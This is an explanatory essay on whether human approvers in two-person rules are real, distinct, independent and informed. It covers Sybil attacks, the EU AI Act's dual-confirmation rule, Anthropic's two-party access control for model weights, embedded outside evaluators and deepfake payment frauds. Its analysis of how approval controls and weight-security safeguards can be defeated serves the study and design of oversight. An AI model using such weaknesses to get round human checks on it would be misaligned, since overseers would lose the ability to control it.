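# Verifying that human overseers are real and independent people

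## What a second approval is supposed to guarantee

At a large bank, one employee enters a payment and a second checks it before the bank processes it, so neither can move the money alone. Armed forces use the same arrangement for nuclear weapons, software companies use it for changes to important code, and the European Union's AI Act requires it when certain AI systems identify a person from biometric data. These are all forms of *multi-party approval*, a rule that an action goes ahead only if at least k of n designated people approve it. The bank payment follows a 2-of-2 rule. A company that needs signatures from any three of its five directors to make a payment follows a 3-of-5 rule, and it can still pay its suppliers when two directors are away.

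A related control is *separation of duties*, which splits a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it alone. The people involved need not all approve the same thing. David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), took their model from bookkeeping, where one employee authorises a purchase, another records the arrival of the goods, and another authorises the payment. The books will then match what is in the warehouse unless some of the employees conspire. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about leaked secrets, and that computer systems should be designed with separation of duties too.

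Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "separation of privilege", is the idea behind multi-party approval. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it mattered for computers. If a lock needs two keys, its owner can keep the keys apart and make different people responsible for them, and from then on "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get past it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Levchenko (2017) reproduced the whole page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

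The argument holds only if each accident or deception affects just one key-holder. A single forged document that deceives both of them is enough to open the lock.

Honest mistakes can get through in the same way. In April 2024 a Citigroup payments employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and the second official assigned to check the transaction let it pass, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relayed the Financial Times. A third employee noticed an hour and a half after the bank had processed it. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said other controls would have stopped a payment of that size from going out, as Lake reported in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (2025). But the second approval was the control meant to catch a wrong figure before processing. An internal report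 counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at the bank in 2024, and 13 in 2023.

### Four conditions

A log with two approvals shows only that the approvals came from two accounts. It is worthless unless four things are true of the people behind those accounts.

Each approver has to be *real*, meaning a living person who is the one the organisation believes it appointed. Suppose a thief uses the finance director's stolen password to approve a transfer. The real treasurer also approves it, believing the payment is in order. The director might have objected, but never saw it.

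The approvers have to be *distinct* people. An engineer who once worked for the company as a contractor may still have the old account as well as the new one. If both accounts are on the list of reviewers, the engineer can supply both approvals for a code change.

The two approvers have to be *independent*. Even real, distinct approvers who know exactly what they are signing can engage in *collusion*, secretly agreeing to approve what the rule was meant to stop, for example in order to split the proceeds. A milder failure of independence occurs without any secret agreement, when a junior approver signs whatever the head of department has already signed.

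Each approver also has to be *informed* about the action. Two honest people in separate offices may each read "routine update" on a screen that an intruder has altered, and authorise something different.

Independence concerns what passes between the approvers, such as orders, bribes or deference, while being informed concerns what each of them knows about the action. The two people with the altered screen never spoke to each other, yet both failed because of the same deception. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event or deception defeats several checks at once. Citigroup's two employees also seem to have approved without being informed, since both missed a wrong number. Nobody has suggested that either was an impostor or that they conspired.

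### Which check establishes which condition

People often speak of "verifying" an approver as if it were one operation. There are at least three, and they establish different things.

*Identity proofing* means establishing who someone is before giving them an account. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divide it into steps. The account provider collects documents and personal details to pick out one individual among its users. It checks that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. Then it confirms that the documents belong to the applicant, for example by comparing the applicant's face with a photograph. At the strictest level, a trained agent deals directly with the applicant in a session at a controlled site, and the provider records at least one biometric characteristic. NIST's listed threats include stolen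 passports, fake driving licences, invented people with a manufactured credit history, and *deepfakes*, which are synthetic audio or video that imitate a particular person, sometimes live during a call.

All this is aimed at the "real" condition. It does less for distinctness, because NIST asks for uniqueness only within the population that one provider serves. Someone who enrols with two providers can have two properly proofed identities. Even a single provider may let one person hold several accounts, such as one as a private citizen and one as the representative of a business. The provider must then keep a map of all accounts that share a government identifier or the same core details, and have a documented process for reviewing them for fraud. Approval software that counts accounts without consulting this map can count one person twice, even if every step of the identity proofing worked.

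*Authentication* happens after proofing, at each login or approval, and checks that the user controls the credentials issued to the account holder. NIST (2025) sets separate assurance levels for it. A strong method is the *hardware security key*, a physical device that holds a secret key and signs login or approval requests without revealing the key. But authentication is only as reliable as the proofing before it, because an impostor who was issued a security key can use it to pass every later check.

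The distinction between accounts and people is old. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a computer grants permissions to a "principal" rather than a person, and a principal that several individuals may use is a "protection group". The reverse case, in which one individual uses several principals, is a greater risk to an approval rule.

*Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a human being who holds no other account in the same system. It need not include a name. For instance, a *personhood credential* is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one, and each issuer gives a person at most one. This is enough for an online vote among strangers, but a bank that needs approval from its treasurer specifically also needs identity proofing.

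No document can show that two people are independent, but organisations can make dependence harder to arrange. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, includes "dual authorization" (two-person control) and suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. How much rotation helps depends on how readily people collude, which researchers have studied in experiments. The catalogue also tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

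| Measure | Real | Distinct | Independent | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Yes, at enrolment | Within one provider, if it looks for duplicates | No | No |
| Authentication | Only that someone with the right credentials is present | No | No | No |
| Proof of personhood | A human being, not necessarily a named one | Within one system | No | No |
| Rotating the duty | No | No | In part | No |
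| Showing each approver the action by a separate route | No | No | No | In part |

### How much a third approver adds

The usual reason for adding approvers is arithmetic. Suppose a false request deceives any one approver with probability p = 0.1. If the approvers' errors are statistically independent, the chance that it deceives all k of them is

P = pᵏ

which gives 1% for two approvers and 0.1% for three. Each extra person makes the safeguard ten times better.

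Errors with a shared cause change the picture, and reliability engineers met the problem with pumps and valves long before anyone applied it to digital approvals. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy, and date the first guideline on modelling them to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the same year as Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. A common approximation is the one in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*. It splits a component's failures into a fraction β that comes from shared causes, such as vibration or bad maintenance, and a remainder 1 − β that strikes each component separately. For approvers the formula becomes

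P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ᵏ

The first term is the chance of a shared cause that deceives everybody. The second is the chance that all k approvers fail separately, for reasons of their own. With β = 0.3, two approvers fail together with probability 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. Three fail together with probability 0.03 + 0.07³ = 0.0303, or about 3.0%. (Adding the terms ignores a small overlap between them. Correcting for it moves these answers by less than 0.02 percentage points.)

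| Approvers, all of whom must agree | No shared cause | β = 0.15 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

When the shared fraction β is 0.3, a third approver cuts the risk by about an eighth, compared with nine-tenths under independence. Adding more approvers never brings the risk below βp, which is 3%. Halving β works better, since two approvers with β = 0.15 leave less risk than a hundred with β = 0.3. The third approver's salary would therefore be better spent on giving the second approver a different source of information.

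The 30% is only an illustration, but it is plausible. Nuclear safety analysts have long avoided treating human errors as independent, because doing so produces unrealistically small probabilities. One of their methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), uses five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next (zero, low, moderate, high and complete). With p = 0.1, the chance of a second error after a first is 23% under moderate dependence, calculated as (1 + 6p)/7, and 55% under high dependence, calculated as (1 + p)/2. The example with β = 0.3 gives 35%, which is between the two. THERP's equations are also rough, and Yang and Park set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

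The Citigroup error shows how colleagues might miss a mistake for the same reason. Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli told Lake that two employees missing the same mistake could point to gaps in training, alert thresholds, or complacency about checking. Any of these would also affect a third employee from the same department.

Accepting any two of three approvers has a smaller effect in the same direction, because it gives an attacker more chances than requiring two named people. With p = 0.1 and no shared cause, the probability of deceiving at least two of three people is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, against 1% for two out of two. A spare approver keeps work moving during holidays but makes approval less secure.

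### One person with several accounts

Duplicate accounts do their damage more simply. Take a k-of-n rule and a person who controls m of the n accounts, where m is no more than k. That person supplies m approvals and needs k − m more from other people. Counting the person as well, the number of people who must go along with the action falls from k to

k − m + 1

Under a 3-of-5 rule, if one person controls two of the accounts (m = 2), then 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 people are enough to approve. The log will contain approvals from three different accounts, as the rule requires, but only two people will have given them. If one person controls three accounts (m = 3), that person can approve alone, and the rule no longer guarantees that anyone else has agreed.

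A dishonest insider with one account under a 3-of-5 rule must persuade at least two of the other four approvers. If the insider can try all four and each has an independent 0.1 probability of being persuaded, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. With an undetected second account among the five, the insider needs to persuade only one of the remaining three. The chance of success rises to 27%, about five times as high, even though the other approvers are as careful as before.

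### Why strangers cannot simply be counted

Within one company, good staff records are mostly enough to find duplicate approvers. Finding them is much harder when the approvers are strangers who meet only over a network. Douceur analysed this problem and named it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a *Sybil attack*, one party gains influence by operating many accounts that a system counts as different people. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which protect a file by storing copies on several strangers' computers. The copies don't protect the file if one stranger controls all the computers.

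Douceur's model favors the defenders. Every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and ordinary cryptography stops anyone from stealing another participant's identity. The model lacks only a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant. A participant can therefore judge newcomers only by testing them directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

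A direct test requires a task that one machine could not do on behalf of two, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit or storing a large amount of data. Douceur proved two limits on such tests. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants (rounded down), because the test cannot require more than the weakest participant can do. And unless all newcomers take the test at the same moment, an attacker can reuse one machine to pass it under any number of names, one after another.

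If a participant accepts any newcomer for whom q accepted identities vouch, q attackers can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. A smaller group with enough computing power can do the same after passing the direct test under q names. Even one attacker with a single weak machine can gain extra identities if honest participants hold their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20 identities, each with five honest vouchers.

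A system without an authority could escape these results only if its participants had nearly equal resources, everyone took the tests simultaneously, and it required more participants to vouch for an identity than there were attackers. Douceur judged that no large system could meet those conditions. The results do not apply to a company that hires its approvers and can check them, because the company is the authority. Douceur also warned about authorities that people rely on without noticing. Some networks told machines apart by their internet addresses, which made them dependent on whoever allocates addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have undermined those networks. An employer that trusts passports similarly depends on the passport office.

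Designers who cannot accept Douceur's conditions have three main options. They can bring back a central authority that certifies people, tie influence to a scarce resource so that fake identities cost money, or use the social graph, the record of who knows or trusts whom. Fake accounts can link to each other freely but tend to have few links to honest people, and software can look for that pattern. Certification has drawn the most support by default. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

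*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the scarce-resource approach falls short. If an attacker can divide the resource, reuse it and move it between identities, the cost of maintaining the influence of s separate participants over T rounds grows more slowly than s × T, because one large purchase serves for every later round. Computing hardware and money can both be used this way. In Bitcoin, where influence depends on computing power, the four largest mining pools have routinely controlled more than half of it, although thousands of miners appear to take part. A rule that requires three people also needs a count of people, and these systems count machines or coins. The paper also notes that the social-graph approach depends on assumptions about the shape of the network that may not hold.

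The cost keeps pace with both s and T only if each participant has to supply something new every round that nobody can hand over, such as a human being's presence in real time. This is the argument for proof of personhood. Maleki and colleagues add that the guarantee lasts only as long as people cannot sell or share the credential, or let software use it for them. Someone who buys two other people's verified accounts controls three approvals, and k − m + 1 applies as it does to the engineer with the old contractor login.

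## Rules that require two people to approve actions involving AI

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two "natural persons" (human beings) to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. One officer confirming twice from separate logins would break this rule, even if the software accepted both confirmations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a two-person rule for its own staff. In late 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. These arrangements define who takes part much more clearly than what would make the participants' judgements independent.

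### Confirming a face match

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification systems. The Act defines these as AI systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An example is a camera in a railway station whose software compares every passing face with photographs of wanted people. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is not covered, because it only confirms that the traveller is who they claim to be.

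The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If software at a station flags a passenger as a wanted man, two officers have to agree before anyone stops him on that basis. No second opinion is required when the first officer rejects a match, so the rule protects people from wrong matches but does not help catch missed ones.

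The reason, according to recital 73 of the Act, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. But software often produces a false match because the passenger looks like the wanted man, and the same resemblance can mislead both officers. Suppose the software wrongly flags 50 passengers a day. With the error rates used earlier for approvers (p = 0.1 and β = 0.3), one officer working alone would confirm five of these false matches, and two officers would both confirm about 1.7. The second officer would do better to check something other than the two photographs, such as whether the wanted man is already in prison.

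Under Recital 73, the two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. To avoid unnecessary burden and delay, the recital also provides that it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. Under Article 12(3), those logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

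An inspector can therefore expect to find two names in the log, but cannot tell from it whether the second officer studied the pictures or pressed "confirm" because the first officer already had. The word "separately" suggests that each officer should reach a judgement alone, but neither the article nor the recital requires the software to hide the first officer's verdict from the second. Hiding it would take little effort and would make the second name much better evidence of an independent judgement.

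A wide exception also lifts the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A member state can therefore exempt its own police by law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

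### Access to model weights

Anthropic's rule protects *model weights*, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the company's safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic introduced the rule as part of its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the model Claude Opus 4, describes the procedure. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a hardware security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

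The expiry of access matters as much as the second person's approval. If employees had permanent access to the weights, a thief who took over one of their accounts could use it at any time. Under this procedure, a stolen account has no access until somebody else grants it. Anthropic claimed that this makes the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

Anthropic did not define the second party, beyond calling the step "peer review". An October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, used the phrase "employee approval". Under that wording, the approver could be a close friend of the requester or a junior employee whom the requester manages. Anthropic also described the security key as a requirement for the requester, but did not explain how the approver authenticates. The approver probably uses one too, since hardware keys are among Anthropic's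 general login controls.

A weaker point is that the approver's main source of information is a justification from the requester, whom the approver is supposed to be checking. A colleague who knows the project might notice if the justification makes no sense, but one from another team might have little to compare it with. Anthropic did not specify which kind of colleague is needed.

Anthropic's policy at the time called an insider "basic" if the person had no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" if the person had permanent access or could request temporary access. The ASL-3 security standard covered only basic insiders. Everyone who can use the two-party procedure can, by definition, request access, so the standard did not promise protection against the employees whose requests the second party reviews. According to Anthropic, on 14 May 2025 it widened the footnote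 containing this exclusion. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The rule still hinders a dishonest employee, who must deceive or recruit a colleague. But Anthropic justified it as a defence against stolen accounts, not collusion. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said that two-party authorisation was one of several practices it had taken from other security-conscious organisations, and that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

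Under another ASL-3 control, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives security staff time to notice a copy in progress. At one megabyte per second, for instance, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy out. Because the limit does not rely on an approver's judgement, staff could catch a theft even after a lie had deceived both the requester and the approver. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them over time.

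The same 2025 document listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work. Anthropic did not specify whether the two-party rule had exceptions. Outsiders need this basic information to judge the rule, because an emergency route that needs only one person would let anyone who can use it act without a second person's approval.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) is less specific. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and summarises the security part as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may change the specific measures as long as they remain at least as robust. It could therefore replace the second approver with a different safeguard that it considered equally strong, and still keep its promise.

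The policy also recommends a more demanding industry-wide standard for AI systems that can automate AI research. Companies with such systems should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the systems to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. Such a search can cover far more activity than human approvers could, but it may find a theft only after it has happened, whereas an approver can refuse beforehand.

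| Condition | Article 14(5) | Anthropic's rule for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Requires human beings with authority; leaves open how to check their identity | Requires a security key from the requester; leaves open how the approver authenticates |
| Distinct | Requires at least two people; sets no check for duplicate accounts | Requires a second party; describes no check for duplicate accounts |
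| Independent | Requires "separate" verification; allows both people to work for one employer | Calls for peer review; sets no published limit on managers, subordinates or friends |
| Informed | Requires competence and training; does not list what to examine | Gives the approver the requester's justification; names no second source |

### What overseers need, and who stands above them

The table leaves out the two approvers' managers, software and colleagues. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) examined these surroundings as a security problem. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the others at research institutions. Security engineers often begin by diagramming an IT system's parts and the data that passes between them. Ditz and colleagues did this for human oversight, with the overseers as one of the parts.

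The diagram by Ditz and colleagues has six parts: the users, the AI system, the people who oversee it, the software those people rely on, their superiors in the organisation, and an external advisory board. A *privilege boundary* separates parts that have different rights, usually rights to read data or run programs. Ditz and colleagues added the right to intervene, and found five boundaries. Two separate the users from the AI system and from the overseers. A third separates the AI system from the overseers, who need greater rights because they must be able to correct the system or shut it down. The other two separate the overseers from their superiors and from the advisory board.

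For a two-person rule, the most important boundary is the one between the overseers and their superiors. Superiors send the overseers instructions, receive their reports, and have access to the oversight system. If both approvers have the same superior, a single instruction to "just confirm these" reaches both of them, so both checks can fail from a common cause. Article 14(5) allows this arrangement, since both officers may work for one organisation, and Anthropic's published description does not rule it out.

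For the overseers to be effective, Ditz and colleagues adopted four requirements from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others:

- *Epistemic access*: the overseer understands the AI system and the consequences of intervening. An officer who does not know that the station camera performs badly in poor light lacks it.
- *Causal power*: the overseer can change what happens. An officer whose "no" arrives after the arrest lacks it.
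- *Self-control*: the overseer governs their own actions. Threats can take this away, and so can exhaustion.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants oversight to succeed. A bribed officer does not, and a badly treated one may stop caring.

Epistemic access is close to the condition that approvers be informed, but it covers knowledge of the whole system, not only the action on the screen. Self-control and fitting intentions divide the condition of independence into two parts. A threatened officer may want to do the right thing but be unable to, while a bribed officer could do it but doesn't want to. The two problems need different remedies, because the threatened officer needs a safe place to report the threat, and that does nothing to stop an officer who has taken a bribe.

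None of the four conditions corresponds to causal power, so anyone designing an approval rule should also ask whether a refusal actually stops the action. Each of the four requirements describes one overseer at a time, and none requires overseers to be distinct, so a conscientious officer with two accounts could satisfy all four under each account.

For technical protection, Ditz and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor their networks for intruders, encrypt the overseers' data and connections, and keep those connections working when someone floods the network with traffic. They also recommend keeping records of the AI system's components and training data, and having an independent team test the defences regularly. For the overseers themselves, they recommend training and practice exercises in recognising manipulation, a procedure for reporting threats, secure channels for whistleblowers,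 and compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest.

These measures are sensible but generic. Ditz and colleagues took them from the general cybersecurity literature, called them a minimal set, and left it to future research to measure how well they work for human oversight. The set does not include a second overseer. The channels for reporting threats come closest to helping with independence, provided reports do not go to the superior who made the threat.

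### Evaluators from outside the company

Another way to limit a superior's influence is to bring in people who report to someone else. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is a more concrete test of independence than anything in its published rule for model weights.

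Embedded evaluators investigate and publish but, unlike approvers, cannot block a model's training or release by withholding a signature. In Ditz and colleagues' terms, they gain epistemic access without direct causal power. Their influence depends on what they can tell the public, so it matters a great deal who has the right to edit their reports.

Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR evaluators publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A report from the following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates what redaction can involve. The evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right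 to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that relied on it and have to trust METR's judgement.

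OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish their own findings, but under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Apollo's agreement is the most detailed in public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI and have the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

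*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This last right is valuable, but OpenAI still has a say over testimony about itself, and the most important warnings from employees are often the hardest to confirm from documents.

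The evaluators also depend on the company for what they see, so even a fully independent evaluator can judge only what is inside the agreed scope. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

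Commentators have also questioned whether Goodfire and METR are independent. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a broader objection a month before the METR team arrived. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

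The objection about social ties is serious, though METR's willingness to disclose them counts in its favour. Few people have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them know one another. Rules on equity do not cover friendships. Disclosing more relationships would help, as would using evaluators from outside this group.

Making the access compulsory would answer the objection about authority more directly, because a company could not then end the arrangement after a bad report. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a future law on advanced AI. But if the law let the company choose the evaluators, set the scope of their work and decide what to redact, the company would keep most of the control it has now.

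## Faked executives and lawyers who vouch for each other

No one disputes that the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are real people, though they may be too close to the companies. Payment fraudsters, however, have learned to fake the person who confirms an order. An employee who hesitates over an unusual order from the chief executive hears a colleague or an outside lawyer confirm it, but the same criminals are playing both parts. Two such frauds and one US indictment involve about $260 million in total, assuming the prosecutors' figures are right and before subtracting what the victims recovered.

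The criminals rely on *voice cloning* and sometimes on deepfake video. Voice-cloning software learns a person's voice from recordings and can then say anything in that voice. The employees who sent the money were real and used their own accounts, so a hardware security key would not have helped. Their approvals gave no protection because the criminals had misled them, and when they tried to check, they reached the same criminals.

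### Arup's video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after the call, according to Fortune (2024). He then sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, which relayed the initial police statement, reported 15 transfers within a week.

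The invitation was for a meeting with four to six members of staff. A police superintendent told reporters that all the participants except the victim were fake, according to Inquirer's *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*. Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* reports that Arup later confirmed the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

The police believe the employee was watching a recording. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says the fraudsters made it in advance from public footage of the executive and that no interaction took place. The false executive gave his instructions and ended the meeting under a pretext. Further orders arrived by instant message.

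The employee could probably have exposed the fraud by asking a single question, because nobody on the screen could have answered. The fraudsters were counting on him not to ask. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police's cybercrime bureau, told The Standard that subordinates tend not to interrupt their superiors, and that fraudsters pretend to be busy and leave right after giving orders.

One gang produced the whole meeting, so β in the earlier shared-cause calculation for approvers was effectively 1, and five faces provided no more evidence than one. A fraudster may not need extra faces. In May 2024, one posing as the UK finance chief of another multinational spent nearly half an hour on a video call with an employee in Hong Kong and obtained an order for almost HK$4 million, again using altered public footage.

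Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that nobody had compromised any of the company's systems. He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that it used technology to manipulate people. Out of curiosity, he tried making a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took him about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing.

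The fraud was discovered days later, when the employee contacted headquarters (China Daily, 2024). If the 15 transfers were of similar size, contacting headquarters after the first would have saved more than 90% of the money.

### Fideuram and the lawyer who rang

In February 2026, fraudsters targeted Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram's chairman at the time received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction, but the voice was an AI clone. The chairman told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million ($108 million) left the bank. This account comes from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging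 scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

A lawyer is a clever choice for the second voice because lawyers work for a separate firm, which makes them seem independent of the executive, and they have professional reasons to insist on secrecy. But whoever sent the message also supplied this lawyer, and the chairman did not choose the lawyer or place the call.

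In Reuters' account, the fraudsters cloned only the lawyer's voice and impersonated the chief executive only in writing. This may have been deliberate, since the victim, the chairman of a subsidiary, presumably knew the chief executive's voice well and would have been more likely to notice an imitation of it.

The finance department was in a worse position than the chairman, because its instruction really did come from him. If staff had called him to check, he would have honestly told them to go ahead. They needed to check with the parent bank's chief executive, who had supposedly given the order. Few payments clerks would call the head of Italy's biggest lender to question an instruction from their own chairman.

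Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. It recovered about €53 million, or 56% of the total, with help from authorities in China, Portugal and Italy. The thieves had moved the missing money, some €36 million according to the sources, through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrencies. The published figures do not explain the remaining €6 million or so. Monitoring after payment was useful, but it came too late for more than a third of the money.

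### What the New York indictment alleges

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Guy Sheetrit, Jacob Soall and Sharon Hazan with crimes including money laundering, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Police had arrested the three men in Spain and the United Kingdom, and extradition requests were pending. No court has tested the charges, and the law presumes all three innocent.

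The alleged scheme resembles the Fideuram fraud, but on a much larger scale. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) reports that the scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and caused more than $129 million in losses. Prosecutors itemised losses for only six victims, which Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds up to about $31.9 million. Roughly three-quarters of the alleged total therefore has no published breakdown.

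According to the charges summarised in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026), someone posing as the chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential financial matter and sent the employee to a lawyer at a major international firm. An accomplice posing as that lawyer then explained where to wire the money. The group allegedly cloned the executive's voice for phone calls and sometimes imitated the executive's face on video.

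Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes in detail an email that the indictment reproduces, sent on 8 October 2024 to an employee of a New York investment bank. The email arrived through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and it named the outside lawyer to call. An employee who called this lawyer might well have thought they were checking the story, even though they were following the email's instructions.

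Looking up the lawyer would not have helped much either. Prosecutors say the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, often among the world's 50 largest. A search would have shown that the lawyer existed, but not that the lawyer was the person on the phone, which is again the difference between identity proofing and authentication.

Prosecutors also say that Soall, who allegedly played mainly British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to Brinsa's account of the indictment, the lawyer was to tell the employee that there were legal grounds for confidentiality, including insider trading rules, because the company being bought was listed on a stock exchange. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer was to answer that the chief executive had predicted this question and that nobody else had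 signed yet.

That reply ruled out the most obvious check, asking a colleague, by saying that no colleague knew about the deal and that talking to one could break the law. It also made the lawyer more believable, because only someone who had spoken to the chief executive could know about the prediction. The employee could not see that the two impostors had coordinated their stories.

The employee at the New York bank authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the back office, which processes payments, stopped it. Edelson (2026) writes in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that it did so at the last moment. Prosecutors say a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same scheme about a month later.

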